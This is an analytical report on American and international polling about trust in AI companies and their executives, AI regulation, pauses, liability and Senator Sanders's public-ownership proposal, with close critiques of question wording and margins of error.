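Joe Biden was president in August 2024 and Donald Trump was president in February 2026, which probably explains the government figures but doesn't by itself explain why opinion of companies moved too. Democrats lost confidence in both the government and the companies, while Republicans gained confidence in both. Many people in each party may now see the technology companies and the Trump administration as allies. If they saw them as rivals, Democrats who lost confidence in the government might have turned to the companies.

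Reputation scores for individual companies fit that explanation. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's score in the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of well-known brands, was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher. The partisan gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. In Morning Consult's tracking of ten AI brands, average net trust fell among Democrats from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026 but stayed near 18 among Republicans.

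Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from research with Bentley University, reports that the share of Republicans who trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, the largest fall of any political group. Pew has no 2025 figure, so Republicans could have become more confident after the 2024 election and then lost some of that confidence. Gallup's question also covers different companies from Pew's, because "businesses" includes a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications, or the respondent's own employer.

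Gallup found that trust among all adults fell from 31% to 27%, though it is still above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Trust fell much more among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

### Nine executives

In August 2026, the news channel CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab published a survey that asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine AI company executives they trust to act responsibly on AI. A majority distrusted every one of the nine.

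Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, at 35%, according to TechSpot. OpenAI's Sam Altman got 31%, Elon Musk 30% and Mark Zuckerberg 29%. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so those three are effectively tied. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, came last, with 81% saying they didn't trust him. Palantir supplies software to US immigration authorities and AI targeting systems to the Pentagon. Some of those who distrust Karp may have been thinking more about deportations or the war in Gaza than about AI.

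The poll's only answers were "trust" and "don't trust", which add up to about 100% for each executive, so respondents apparently couldn't say that they were unsure or had never heard of the person. A young adult who doesn't know who Dario Amodei is could honestly answer "don't trust" without disliking him. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs*, nevertheless treats the numbers as evidence of loathing.

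In CNBC's poll of young people, 75% distrusted Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, according to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*. When Alvarez and colleagues surveyed registered voters in March, only 47% had heard of Anthropic, and presumably even fewer could have named its chief. Young people may know the company a little better, since voters aged 18 to 30 were generally more aware of AI companies than those 65 or older, by 13 points in OpenAI's case. But even if 65% of CNBC's respondents had heard of Anthropic, more than a third would have been judging the head of a company they didn't know.

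Awareness also varies by gender and education. Men were about 12 percentage points more likely than women to have heard of Anthropic and 25.5 points more likely to have heard of Nvidia. People with a postgraduate degree were 26 points more likely to know of Anthropic than people who had not gone beyond high school. A poll that counts unfamiliarity as distrust may therefore find that women distrust an executive more than men do only because fewer women have heard of the company.

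Other polls show how much the answer options matter. In April 2026, the survey company Verasight asked 2,000 adults for their opinion of several technology executives, and offered both a neutral answer and "not familiar with this person". Half were not familiar with Amodei, according to Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026). Public Policy Polling asked 541 registered voters about other executives in June 2025, and offered "not sure" but no neutral answer, according to its *National Survey Results* (2025).

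| Executive | CNBC, ages 18–34, August 2026 | Verasight, all adults, April 2026 | Public Policy Polling, registered voters, June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 24% trust, 75% don't | 12% favorable, 13% unfavorable, 24% neither, 50% not familiar | – |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 31% trust, 69% don't | 18% favorable, 28% unfavorable, 24% neither, 31% not familiar | 14% favorable, 50% unfavorable, 36% not sure |
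| Sundar Pichai, Google | 26% trust, 75% don't | – | 17% favorable, 55% unfavorable, 28% not sure |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 29% trust, 71% don't | – | 15% favorable, 74% unfavorable, 13% not sure |

Three quarters of young adults distrusted Amodei when they had to choose between trust and distrust, but only about one adult in eight had an unfavorable opinion of him when people could say they didn't know him. The three polls covered different age groups at different times, and a favorable opinion isn't quite the same as trust, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain all of it.

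The ranking of the executives also differs between the polls. CNBC's respondents distrusted Amodei more than Altman. Among Verasight's respondents with a definite opinion, 61% viewed Altman unfavorably and about 52% viewed Amodei unfavorably. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, did better than either. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is* (2026) reports that 18% viewed him favorably and 12% unfavorably, while 45% were not familiar with him. But about 70% of the young adults in CNBC's poll said they didn't trust him.

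Unfamiliarity is much less likely to explain Zuckerberg's bad result. In the Public Policy Polling survey, only 13% were unsure about him and 43% had a very unfavorable opinion of him. In CNBC's poll, 79% of respondents distrusted Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel, but the poll alone can't distinguish people who dislike Thiel or Karp from people who don't know them.

Morning Consult's report suggests that people hold weaker opinions of the industry's leaders in general than CNBC's poll would suggest. Of those surveyed, 12% agreed that the leaders of US AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy, and 28% agreed that the companies are run by people who are not trustworthy. At least 60% therefore agreed with neither statement. Thirty percent agreed that AI companies have too much influence, about half the share in the least one-sided poll that asked directly about tech companies' power.

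People who have an opinion of a particular AI company are often fairly positive about it. In March and April 2026, 17% of adults trusted Anthropic "a lot" or "some" to do the right thing, 9% trusted it "not much" or "not at all", and 73% had no opinion. For OpenAI, the figures were 32%, 23% and 44%. Many of those who trust the companies presumably use their products and like them.

### Being made to choose one

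The tech industry came first when Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, which seems odd given how few people trust AI companies. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten said nobody should regulate AI. Fox's two polling firms interviewed 1,001 registered voters on December 12–15, 2025.

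The tech industry's 4-point lead over Congress is within the margin of error for the difference, which is about 4.5 points. Fox also split the government into three answers. State governments, Congress and the president add up to 61%, more than twice the industry's share. If the only two answers had been "the tech industry" and "the government", the government would probably have won easily.

People can choose an overseer they don't trust. A voter who rates the tech industry 3 out of 10 for trustworthiness, Congress 2 and the president 1 would express distrust of all three if a poll asked about each separately, but would pick the tech industry in Fox's poll. A forced choice shows which option people prefer or dislike least, while a trust rating shows whether they think any option is good enough. So 28% can pick the industry in one poll while only 15% trust AI companies in another.

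Some of the 28% may have favored the industry for reasons other than trust. They might think that companies should be responsible for checking their own products, or that politicians don't understand the technology well enough to regulate it. Fox found that younger voters were among those who favored the industry, but voters under 30 also preferred slower development, so people who want companies to police themselves don't necessarily want them to do as they please.

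Public Policy Polling got a very different result from a similar question in June 2025, which asked voters whom they trust *most* to decide policy on tech issues such as AI. Seven percent chose big tech executives, 24% the federal government and 28% state governments, while 41% were not sure. Leaving out the unsure voters raises the executives' share to about 12%, still well below 28%, so the "not sure" option can't fully explain the difference. "Big tech executives" probably sounds worse than "the tech industry", especially to people who have just rated Zuckerberg, Pichai, Tim Cook, Jeff Bezos and Altman.

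Tech Oversight Project (2025), the advocacy group that published the poll, drew too much from that question when it announced that Americans do not trust Big Tech chief executives to craft policy that affects their lives. That may be true, but the question was about whom people trust most, and someone who trusts the state government a little more than the executives may trust both.

Answers also change when a poll offers an independent body as an option. In CNBC's poll of people under 35, 40% said the federal government must set the rules for AI, 36% said an independent expert body should, and 8% said nobody should regulate AI. Companies and all other answers together received at most 16%. Fox's poll did not offer an independent body, so voters who wanted one had to choose among politicians, the industry and no regulation.

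Three researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, gave people a wider choice in a survey of 2,000 adults in March and April 2025. They asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a partnership between government and business, a partnership of several countries, no oversight, and "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above" (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, presented at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI).

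Among respondents who chose something other than "none of the above", more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues conclude that Americans regard shared control as legitimate. They treat "none of the above" as giving no opinion, which is probably what many respondents meant. But someone who had considered the whole list and trusted nobody on it would naturally give the same answer. The study provides no way to tell these two groups apart. The difference matters because people without an opinion might accept whatever arrangement a government set up, while people who distrust every candidate might not.

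A partnership may also appeal because it avoids a choice between business and government. People who trust neither alone may hope that each will watch the other. The question was also about managing and operating AI systems, not supervising the operators. Respondents could reasonably want a private firm to run the systems and a government agency to inspect the firm, but they could not give that answer.

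### Whether distrust of companies becomes trust in government

Most people who lack confidence in companies don't express confidence in the government either. In Pew's February survey, 59% of adults lacked confidence in companies, and only 25% had even "some" confidence in the government. If that entire 25% also lacked confidence in companies, they would make up about 42% of the 59%. The other 58% or so would either lack confidence in the government too or be unsure. The real share must be higher, because some of the 25% have confidence in both.

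Most people still want the government to act. In a survey of 1,397 adults reached by random phone calls in March 2026, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI use and 13% said it was doing enough (Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Seventy-six percent said businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about how they use AI.

In the Anthropic survey, 71% of respondents wanted the government involved in AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make the decisions and 19% trusted state and local government. At most 39% trusted either level, so at least 32% wanted government involvement without trusting either to decide. These views may be consistent, since people can distrust the government's decisions and still not want AI companies to make them instead.

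In the RAND survey, respondents rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems from 1 to 10, and 48% gave it a 10. Sargent and colleagues used a multinomial logit model to estimate how this rating related to the odds of choosing each option over "none of the above", holding the other measured characteristics fixed. Each extra point on the scale was associated with about 12% higher odds of choosing the US government (coefficient 0.111), 23% higher odds of choosing a partnership of several countries (0.208) and 9% lower odds of choosing private firms (−0.097).

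Compared with otherwise similar people who rated the importance of monitoring AI at 5, people who rated it at 10 had about 1.7 times the odds of choosing the US government and about 2.8 times the odds of choosing the international partnership, which no single government controls. Their odds of choosing private firms were about 40% lower.

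## Polls on regulation, liability and public ownership

In polls, Americans support almost every proposed measure against AI companies, from safety tests to giving the public half of the companies' stock. Much of that support is probably soft, because pollsters rarely mention a measure's drawbacks and many respondents have given it little thought.

### Rules and testing

Large majorities support the mildest proposals. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 89% of 1,690 adults wanted AI companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and the same share wanted independent evaluators to review those systems before release. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 81% would let the federal government block the release of a system "found to pose a risk", including 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans.

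The same people seemed less certain when Verasight asked who should have the final say in safety disputes between the government and AI companies. Forty-nine percent chose the government, 15% chose the companies and 35% weren't sure. The two questions largely overlap, because a government that can block a release has the final say, but only the second let people say they were unsure. Among those who picked a side, 77% picked the government, close to the 81% on the first question. About a third of adults therefore seem to have no firm view on this power, although four in five support it when they have to choose.

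In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in June and July 2026, 68% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. In February and March, 65% had said too little, but with about 1,300 people in each survey, the 3-point rise could easily be due to chance. Even among heavy users of AI, 63% said the government had done too little.

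*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a report by a Rutgers University-led team, found that 59% of respondents wanted AI strictly regulated because of its potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. The question gave a reason for each position, but neither position fits someone who wants moderate rules. The researchers surveyed 5,154 adults online in July 2026. They did not select respondents at random, so the large sample does not guarantee accuracy.

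In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Republicans who are confident that AI acts in the public interest has risen from 45% to 56% since late 2024, while the share of Democrats has fallen from 56% to 44%. Despite their growing confidence, 57% of Republicans still want strict regulation, as do 62% of Democrats.

### Slowing down

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults hold that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between The Associated Press and the research organization NORC, surveyed 2,140 members of a randomly recruited panel on September 24–28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The figure was almost the same in February (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and somewhat lower in a January survey included in Blue Rose Research's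 *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*.

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue Rose, January 2026 | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% |
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

Republicans may have become less worried about the pace of AI development during 2026. In a YouGov (2026) survey in late May and early June, 66% of them said AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 54% in an AP-NORC survey in September. The comparison is weak because the two pollsters recruit people differently. By October, President Trump was arguing against a slowdown because it would give China an advantage, which could have influenced some Republicans.

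In another September poll, Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide AI's future, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor. Half of the 1,502 registered voters polled said AI was moving too fast.

Few voters seem likely to prefer that billionaires decide. "The public" could decide through Congress, a state legislature or a new agency, and people who like the general idea of the public deciding may dislike all three.

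Who Decides, a nonprofit that the New York state legislator Alex Bores had launched the day before, sponsored the poll. The title of Gioino (2026), *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, comes from Bores's description of the group's aim, which nearly matches the poll's main finding. Bores also says that 80% of Americans "across parties" want more regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats but only 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little.

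In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports similar support for a bill that would also ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

In these results, about as many Americans support a pause on advanced AI as think it is moving too fast. Some people who would settle for slower progress probably agreed to a pause because the question made it sound like a safety check. A pause "until it is proven safe" could last six months or forever, depending on what counts as proof.

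### Making the companies pay

Legal liability makes a company pay for harm it causes. Public support for it is high when the harm is specific. In a 2024 YouGov poll, 77% of voters wanted to let candidates for federal office sue to remove deceptive AI content that uses their voice or likeness, according to Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026).

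In a March 2026 Blue Rose poll, 55% of respondents wanted to limit tech companies' profits from AI and make the companies pay for the American jobs lost to it. Another 24% said the companies should profit as much as the free market allows, and 21% weren't sure. The first answer goes well beyond ordinary liability, since a company would have to pay even if it had broken no law. It also combines a limit on profits with payment for lost jobs, so people who wanted only the payment had no good option.

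Respondents were less keen on handing out the money. When asked how the government should protect people from job losses, 54% said it should create good-paying jobs, 17% preferred direct income support and 15% wanted no intervention. Fortune (2026) reports a similar result from a Harris poll for the Milken Institute, in which workers wanted help with the transition rather than "a check to sit it out".

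When Blue Rose asked how to pay for a program to protect workers, 49% of respondents preferred a tax on the companies that profit most from AI and 27% preferred a tax on people with more than $50 million. Trump voters were about as likely as Harris voters to choose the company tax (50% and 47%). Blue Rose did not offer a tax that most respondents would have to pay.

### Workers or innovation

In the best-known question from its March survey, Blue Rose asked 6,594 people from online panels whether helping workers or helping companies innovate should be the government's more important priority as AI grows. Fifty-eight percent chose workers, 20% chose innovation and 22% weren't sure. Trump voters also favored workers, by 50% to 24%.

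The worker option promised new jobs and basic benefits such as health care for people who lose their jobs to AI, "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit". The innovation option promised that America would outcompete the rest of the world, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs".

Blue Rose's full question gave a drawback of helping companies and a drawback of helping workers. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* quoted the first but left out the second. A commenter on Hacker News, an online forum popular with programmers, was reacting to this shortened version when they called it "one of the most loaded poll questions I've ever seen".

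The full question is still lopsided because its two drawbacks are so unequal. As worded, helping workers means tech companies lose some of their profits, which few respondents would mind, while helping companies means Americans lose their jobs. The question leaves out the possibility that aid for workers might raise taxes, or that slower innovation could hurt people outside the industry. Many people also want better health care whatever happens with AI, and a government could help both workers and companies.

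Another version in the Hacker News thread is slanted the other way, toward companies. It includes the possibility that helping workers could end up "reducing efficiency and slowing innovation", but lists no drawback to helping companies.

A balanced question would state a drawback for the public in each option. One option might be to pay for retraining and health care for workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if taxes rise and American companies develop AI more slowly. The other might be to help companies develop AI faster, even if more people lose their jobs and get no extra help. Respondents should be able to answer "both", "neither" or "not sure", and half of them should see the options in reverse order. The pollster could also show a separate random group the same options without the drawbacks, to find out how much the drawbacks affect people's answers.

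About eight in ten people in an AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect workers, and about half said the same of promoting innovation, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The poll had people rate each priority separately, so they didn't have to choose between them, but protecting workers would probably still come first if they did.

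The size of the lead is less certain. When the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator added an objection about big government to its question on government AI experts, Republican support fell by 21 points. If 21 percent of all Blue Rose respondents had switched from workers to innovation, the 38-point lead for workers would have become a 4-point deficit.

Blue Rose also has a political interest in the subject. It tests campaign videos, and the same presentation reports that populist messages about AI increase support for Democrats more than messages on other topics do.

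### Half of the stock

Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for public ownership is the most drastic proposal that has been polled in detail. Verasight told respondents about a bill that would make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". About half of them, chosen at random, read that Sanders had proposed it, while the rest read only that "a Senator" had.

| Answer | Sanders named (841 people) | "A Senator" (849 people) |
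| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly support | 24% | 21% |
| Somewhat support | 40% | 48% |
| Somewhat oppose | 21% | 20% |
| Strongly oppose | 15% | 12% |

Total support was 64% with Sanders's name and 69% without it. Because Verasight assigned people at random, only the name or chance can explain the gap. For two separate groups, the margin of error on the difference is

margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

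where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in favor and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. The first term is 0.64 × 0.36 / 841, or 0.000274, and the second is 0.69 × 0.31 / 849, or 0.000252. The square root of their sum is 0.0229, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.045, or 4.5 points. Verasight's weighting widens its margins by nearly a fifth, which brings this one to about 5.3 points. So the name may have cost the plan as much as 10 points, or nothing at all.

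The clearest change is in the share of people who somewhat supported the plan, which was 8 points lower when Verasight named Sanders. Strong support didn't fall. Naming him may therefore have put off lukewarm supporters, although picking the biggest change from four rows makes a chance result more likely.

Support among Republicans was 59% without the name and 48% with it. If each half of the sample had about 300 Republicans, the margin of error on that difference would be about 9 points, so the drop is probably real. Verasight reports that 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans supported the unnamed version, which doesn't fit its total of 69% very well. The party figures average 69% only if about half the sample was Republican, or if the sample included people outside all three groups who were much less supportive.

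Many respondents had presumably never heard of the plan, and a senator's name gives them a quick way to judge it. In a real debate everyone would know whose bill it was, so 64% is the better estimate of support, though it predates any campaign against the bill. According to Webull, Sanders wrote on X that "69% of Americans support my bill", but that figure comes from the respondents who didn't know whose bill it was.

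Verasight also asked only about stock, not about control of the companies. Respondents may have been thinking of the payments, which Sanders's office puts at about $1,000 a year for each American. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders says the payments matter less than giving the public 50% representation at every major AI company, so that the public's representatives could block harmful decisions. Someone could want the payments without wanting government appointees to vote on what OpenAI releases, especially since so few people trust the government to make decisions about AI.

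Respondents didn't hear the case against the plan either. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* reports that critics warn seizing stock would discourage investment and drive AI development abroad. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) objects that public ownership would tie the public interest to the companies' profits. For example, a government that owned half of an AI company might hesitate to pass a safety rule that would lower the company's share price.

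### Why almost every proposal is popular

Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content, out of politeness or to finish a survey faster. It probably adds a few points to results like Verasight's 89% support for safety testing. But 60% of the same respondents disagreed that AI is having a positive impact on society, and 53% disagreed that they were excited about what it could bring to their lives. Agreement bias alone can't explain why only about one in ten opposed the tests.

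The lack of any stated drawback probably matters more. Safety testing sounds sensible if it has no downside, and few people would defend releasing a dangerous system untested. Gallup did mention a drawback in a 2025 poll that Public Citizen cites, and 80% still wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But slower development is hardly a drawback to the majority who think AI is moving too fast. A tougher question would mention higher prices, or losses for people whose retirement savings include shares in AI companies.

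Many people also know little about AI. The Rutgers researchers asked respondents to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48%, about what guessing would produce. People can want AI tested without understanding it, just as they can want medicines tested without understanding chemistry. But few are likely to have compared a public stock fund with a tax or a cap on profits.

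Verasight's questions on safety rules and stock had no "not sure" option. In the three questions that had one, 33% to 56% of people chose it.

Opinions formed on the spot can change with small differences in question wording. When Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% of respondents were optimistic and 39% pessimistic, compared with 44% and 41% when it asked about AI's "future development".

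### An advocate's selection

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wants strict rules for AI, collected more than 20 polls in an April 2026 memo. The polls mostly show support for rules and caution, so they don't back up the memo's conclusion that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". In one of them, by the Future of Life Institute, nearly three-quarters of adults favored slow, heavily regulated development, and only 17% said that AI as capable as human experts should never be developed.

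The memo also says its findings are consistent across dozens of polls "over the past decade", but the oldest poll it lists is from December 2021. Five of the polls came from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation.

In the December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favored a careful approach to AI to manage potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. One entry cites the poll for the claim that 80% of voters say "go slow" on AI. The number is right, but "careful" doesn't mean quite the same thing as "slow", since a voter could want thorough testing and still hope for quick progress.

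Public Citizen adds, also correctly, that only about one in ten of those voters thought the president should regulate AI, but it leaves out the most popular answer to the same question, which was the tech industry itself. Elsewhere in the memo, it cites a 2023 poll to say that Americans reject self-regulation by the industry "by a 6-1 margin". The Fox result doesn't refute that claim, because the question split the government into several options.

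### Where AI ranks

Blue Rose ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters in early 2026, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. According to Gizmodo, that rank still put AI ahead of guns, climate change and abortion, all of which can decide how some people vote. AI came last of 13 issues in the September poll for Who Decides, but the two rankings aren't directly comparable because each depends on which other issues were listed.

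A low rank may also understate AI's importance if people worry about it as part of a broader concern. Blue Rose argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat from a system already rigged for the elite. A truck driver who fears losing work to self-driving trucks might well rank "jobs" above "AI", and a pollster couldn't tell that the two were connected.

Voters who care most about AI have no obvious party to support. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither.

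## Surveys outside the United States

Distrust of technology companies is common in Britain and several other rich countries, and much less common in India, Nigeria and China. But hardly any surveys outside the United States have asked whether too few companies control AI. Pollsters have mostly asked whom people trust to develop or regulate AI, so the evidence on attitudes to concentrated power is indirect.

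### Britain

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, has asked the questions most similar to those in the American surveys. It surveyed 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 84% worried that the government would put "the needs of the technology sector" before the public's when it regulates AI, and that 51% did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest.

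At least 33% of respondents therefore worried about the government without saying they distrusted the companies (84 + 49 − 100 = 33). They had some grounds for worry, because the Labour Party had promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" before the 2024 election and had not proposed a bill 18 months after winning it.

The "technology sector" also includes small British start-ups. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* describes the 84% as fearing that the government will prioritise its partnerships with large technology companies. That sounds much more like a complaint about concentrated power than the words Parker quotes.

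The 84% can't show that the British worry more than Americans do. When the Tech Oversight Project asked Americans about the Trump administration's closeness to Big Tech, 54% were critical, but that question also offered a favorable view of the administration. Saying you are "concerned" is a weaker commitment than choosing a critical view over a favorable one. Parker also uses the results to argue for stricter regulation. The public seems to want this too, since 89% said it was important that AI is regulated independently. In an earlier survey of 3,513 UK residents, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous round, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025).

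### Richer and poorer countries

The broadest survey of trust in the companies themselves is *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI. It surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, a little over 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The researchers asked how much confidence people had in various bodies "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public".

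In emerging economies such as India, Brazil and Nigeria, 84% had confidence in big technology companies, compared with 64% in advanced economies such as Germany, Japan and the United States. Both figures include people with "moderate" confidence, which is one reason they are much higher than the 15% of Americans who told Anthropic's pollster that they trust AI companies to make the decisions.

| Confidence in | Economies | Low or very low | Moderate | High or very high |
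| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Big technology companies | Advanced | 36% | 34% | 30% |
| Big technology companies | Emerging | 16% | 29% | 55% |
| Own government | Advanced | 42% | 32% | 26% |
| Own government | Emerging | 35% | 26% | 39% |

In advanced economies, more people had low confidence in the companies than high confidence. Confidence in governments was even lower. Governments also did worse than companies when Morning Consult asked Americans who uses AI responsibly.

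Americans weren't unusual among people in rich countries. The Melbourne study lists eight countries with comparatively low confidence in big technology companies, from France (60% at least moderately confident) down to New Zealand (46%). The other six are the United States, Britain, Sweden, Denmark, Canada and Australia. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* places distrust "almost entirely" in the English-speaking developed world, which seems too narrow, since the Melbourne list includes France, Sweden and Denmark.

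The gap between richer and poorer countries is probably real, but online panels make it hard to tell how large it is. Eighty-seven percent of the Indian respondents had a university degree, as did 78% of the Nigerians and 76% of the Chinese, compared with 31% of the Germans. In the survey as a whole, graduates trusted AI more than other people did. Ninety-two percent of the Indian respondents used AI at least every few months, but when Pew interviewed Indians face to face in early 2025, only 46% had heard or read even a little about it.

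The pattern of differences between countries held when the researchers accounted for age and education. But that check in effect compares graduates in Delhi with graduates in Berlin, so it can't show what Indian farmers who have never joined an online panel think.

Translation adds some uncertainty. One translator put each questionnaire into the local language and another put it back into English, which should catch wrong words, but "moderate confidence" may still express different levels of confidence in Hindi and Japanese. People in some countries may also be more inclined to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. In the United Arab Emirates, 57% agreed that AI regulation is needed, and a majority also agreed that there is already too much of it. Someone could hold both views, but this tendency to agree may explain part of the overlap.

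### China

More than 90% of the Chinese respondents in the Melbourne study had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, but they may not have had the same companies in mind as the French or American respondents. The study's examples include the Chinese companies Huawei and Tencent, as well as Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Google, Facebook and ChatGPT aren't openly available in mainland China, so the Chinese figure probably largely reflects confidence in domestic companies.

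Sixty-nine percent of Chinese respondents agreed that current laws and safeguards on AI are adequate, compared with a third or less in the United States, Britain and Germany. If people believe the state keeps Tencent in check, they have less reason to worry about the company's power. Control over AI would then still be concentrated, but in the state, and the survey had no question about that.

Some respondents may not have felt free to answer honestly. Criticizing Tencent is presumably safer than criticizing the Communist Party, but the same question also asked about confidence in the government, and people taking an online survey can't be sure who will see their answers. The 90% figure could therefore be too high by an unknown amount.

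Pollsters can get around this with a list experiment. People in one group see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. People in a second group see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "technology companies have too much power". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about half of the second group must agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual has said so. The Melbourne researchers asked their question directly instead of using this method.

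Changes over time are a little more informative than levels if the pressure on respondents stays the same. The public relations firm Edelman found that trust in technology companies fell 3 points globally going into 2026 but rose in a few countries, including China (Jones, 2026, *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*).

### Trust in governments to regulate AI

Pew has better samples from poorer countries, but it asked about governments instead of companies. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) covers 25 countries, not including China. Between January and April 2025, Pew asked 28,333 adults outside the United States and 3,605 Americans how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the US and China to regulate AI effectively. It interviewed people by phone in 13 countries and in person in ten, including India and Nigeria.

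Across the countries surveyed, a median of 55% trusted their own country at least somewhat, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the US and 27% China. These shares varied widely between countries. The last column of this table gives the share of people in the Melbourne study who had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies.

| Country | Trust own country | Trust EU | Trust US | Trust China | Confidence in big tech |
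| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | 47% | 47% | 21% | 17% | 60% |
| Britain | 57% | 56% | 37% | 24% | 46–60% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% | 46–60% |
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% | over 90% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% | over 90% |
| China | – | – | – | – | over 90% |

In India, 89% trusted their country to regulate AI, but only 46% said they had heard or read anything about it. At least 43% therefore trusted their country to regulate a technology they did not report knowing about. They were probably expressing trust in India or its government rather than an opinion about AI policy.

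The answers about foreign powers have a similar problem. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favorable view of the US trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavorable view. In Australia, the figures were 53% on the political right and 15% on the left. In Germany, 43% of supporters of the far-right party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of other Germans, although both groups live under the same EU rules.

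It is also hard to infer people's views of companies from their trust in a regulator. A German who trusts the EU to regulate AI may be relaxed about Google's power because the EU oversees the company, or may be alarmed by that power and counting on the EU to act.

Pew surveyed people on the subject again between February and June 2026, polling more than 50,000 people in 37 countries. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) lists Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka among the places where people trust China more. None of these four countries was in the 2025 survey, so their results don't show a shift toward China. In 2025, Indonesians and South Africans already trusted China more than the US on AI.

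WRVO's *China and Xi favored over U.S. and Trump in many nations* (2026) reports that by spring 2026, more people viewed China favorably than viewed the US favorably in 25 of 36 countries and territories, after years in which the US had usually led. If trust in a country to regulate AI still follows general opinion of that country, trust in the US has probably fallen.

The 2026 survey also found pessimism about AI's effect on economic inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Yet in a Gallup survey from the same month, positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People can like a technology and still expect the rich to get most of the benefit, so hopefulness about AI doesn't mean they are content with who controls it.

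### Companies from abroad

In most countries the leading AI companies are foreign, which gives people a reason to dislike them that Americans don't have. A Dane who distrusts Meta may object to its size, to Mark Zuckerberg's control of it, or to depending on the United States. Danes also can't vote in elections for the US Congress, which could break Meta up.

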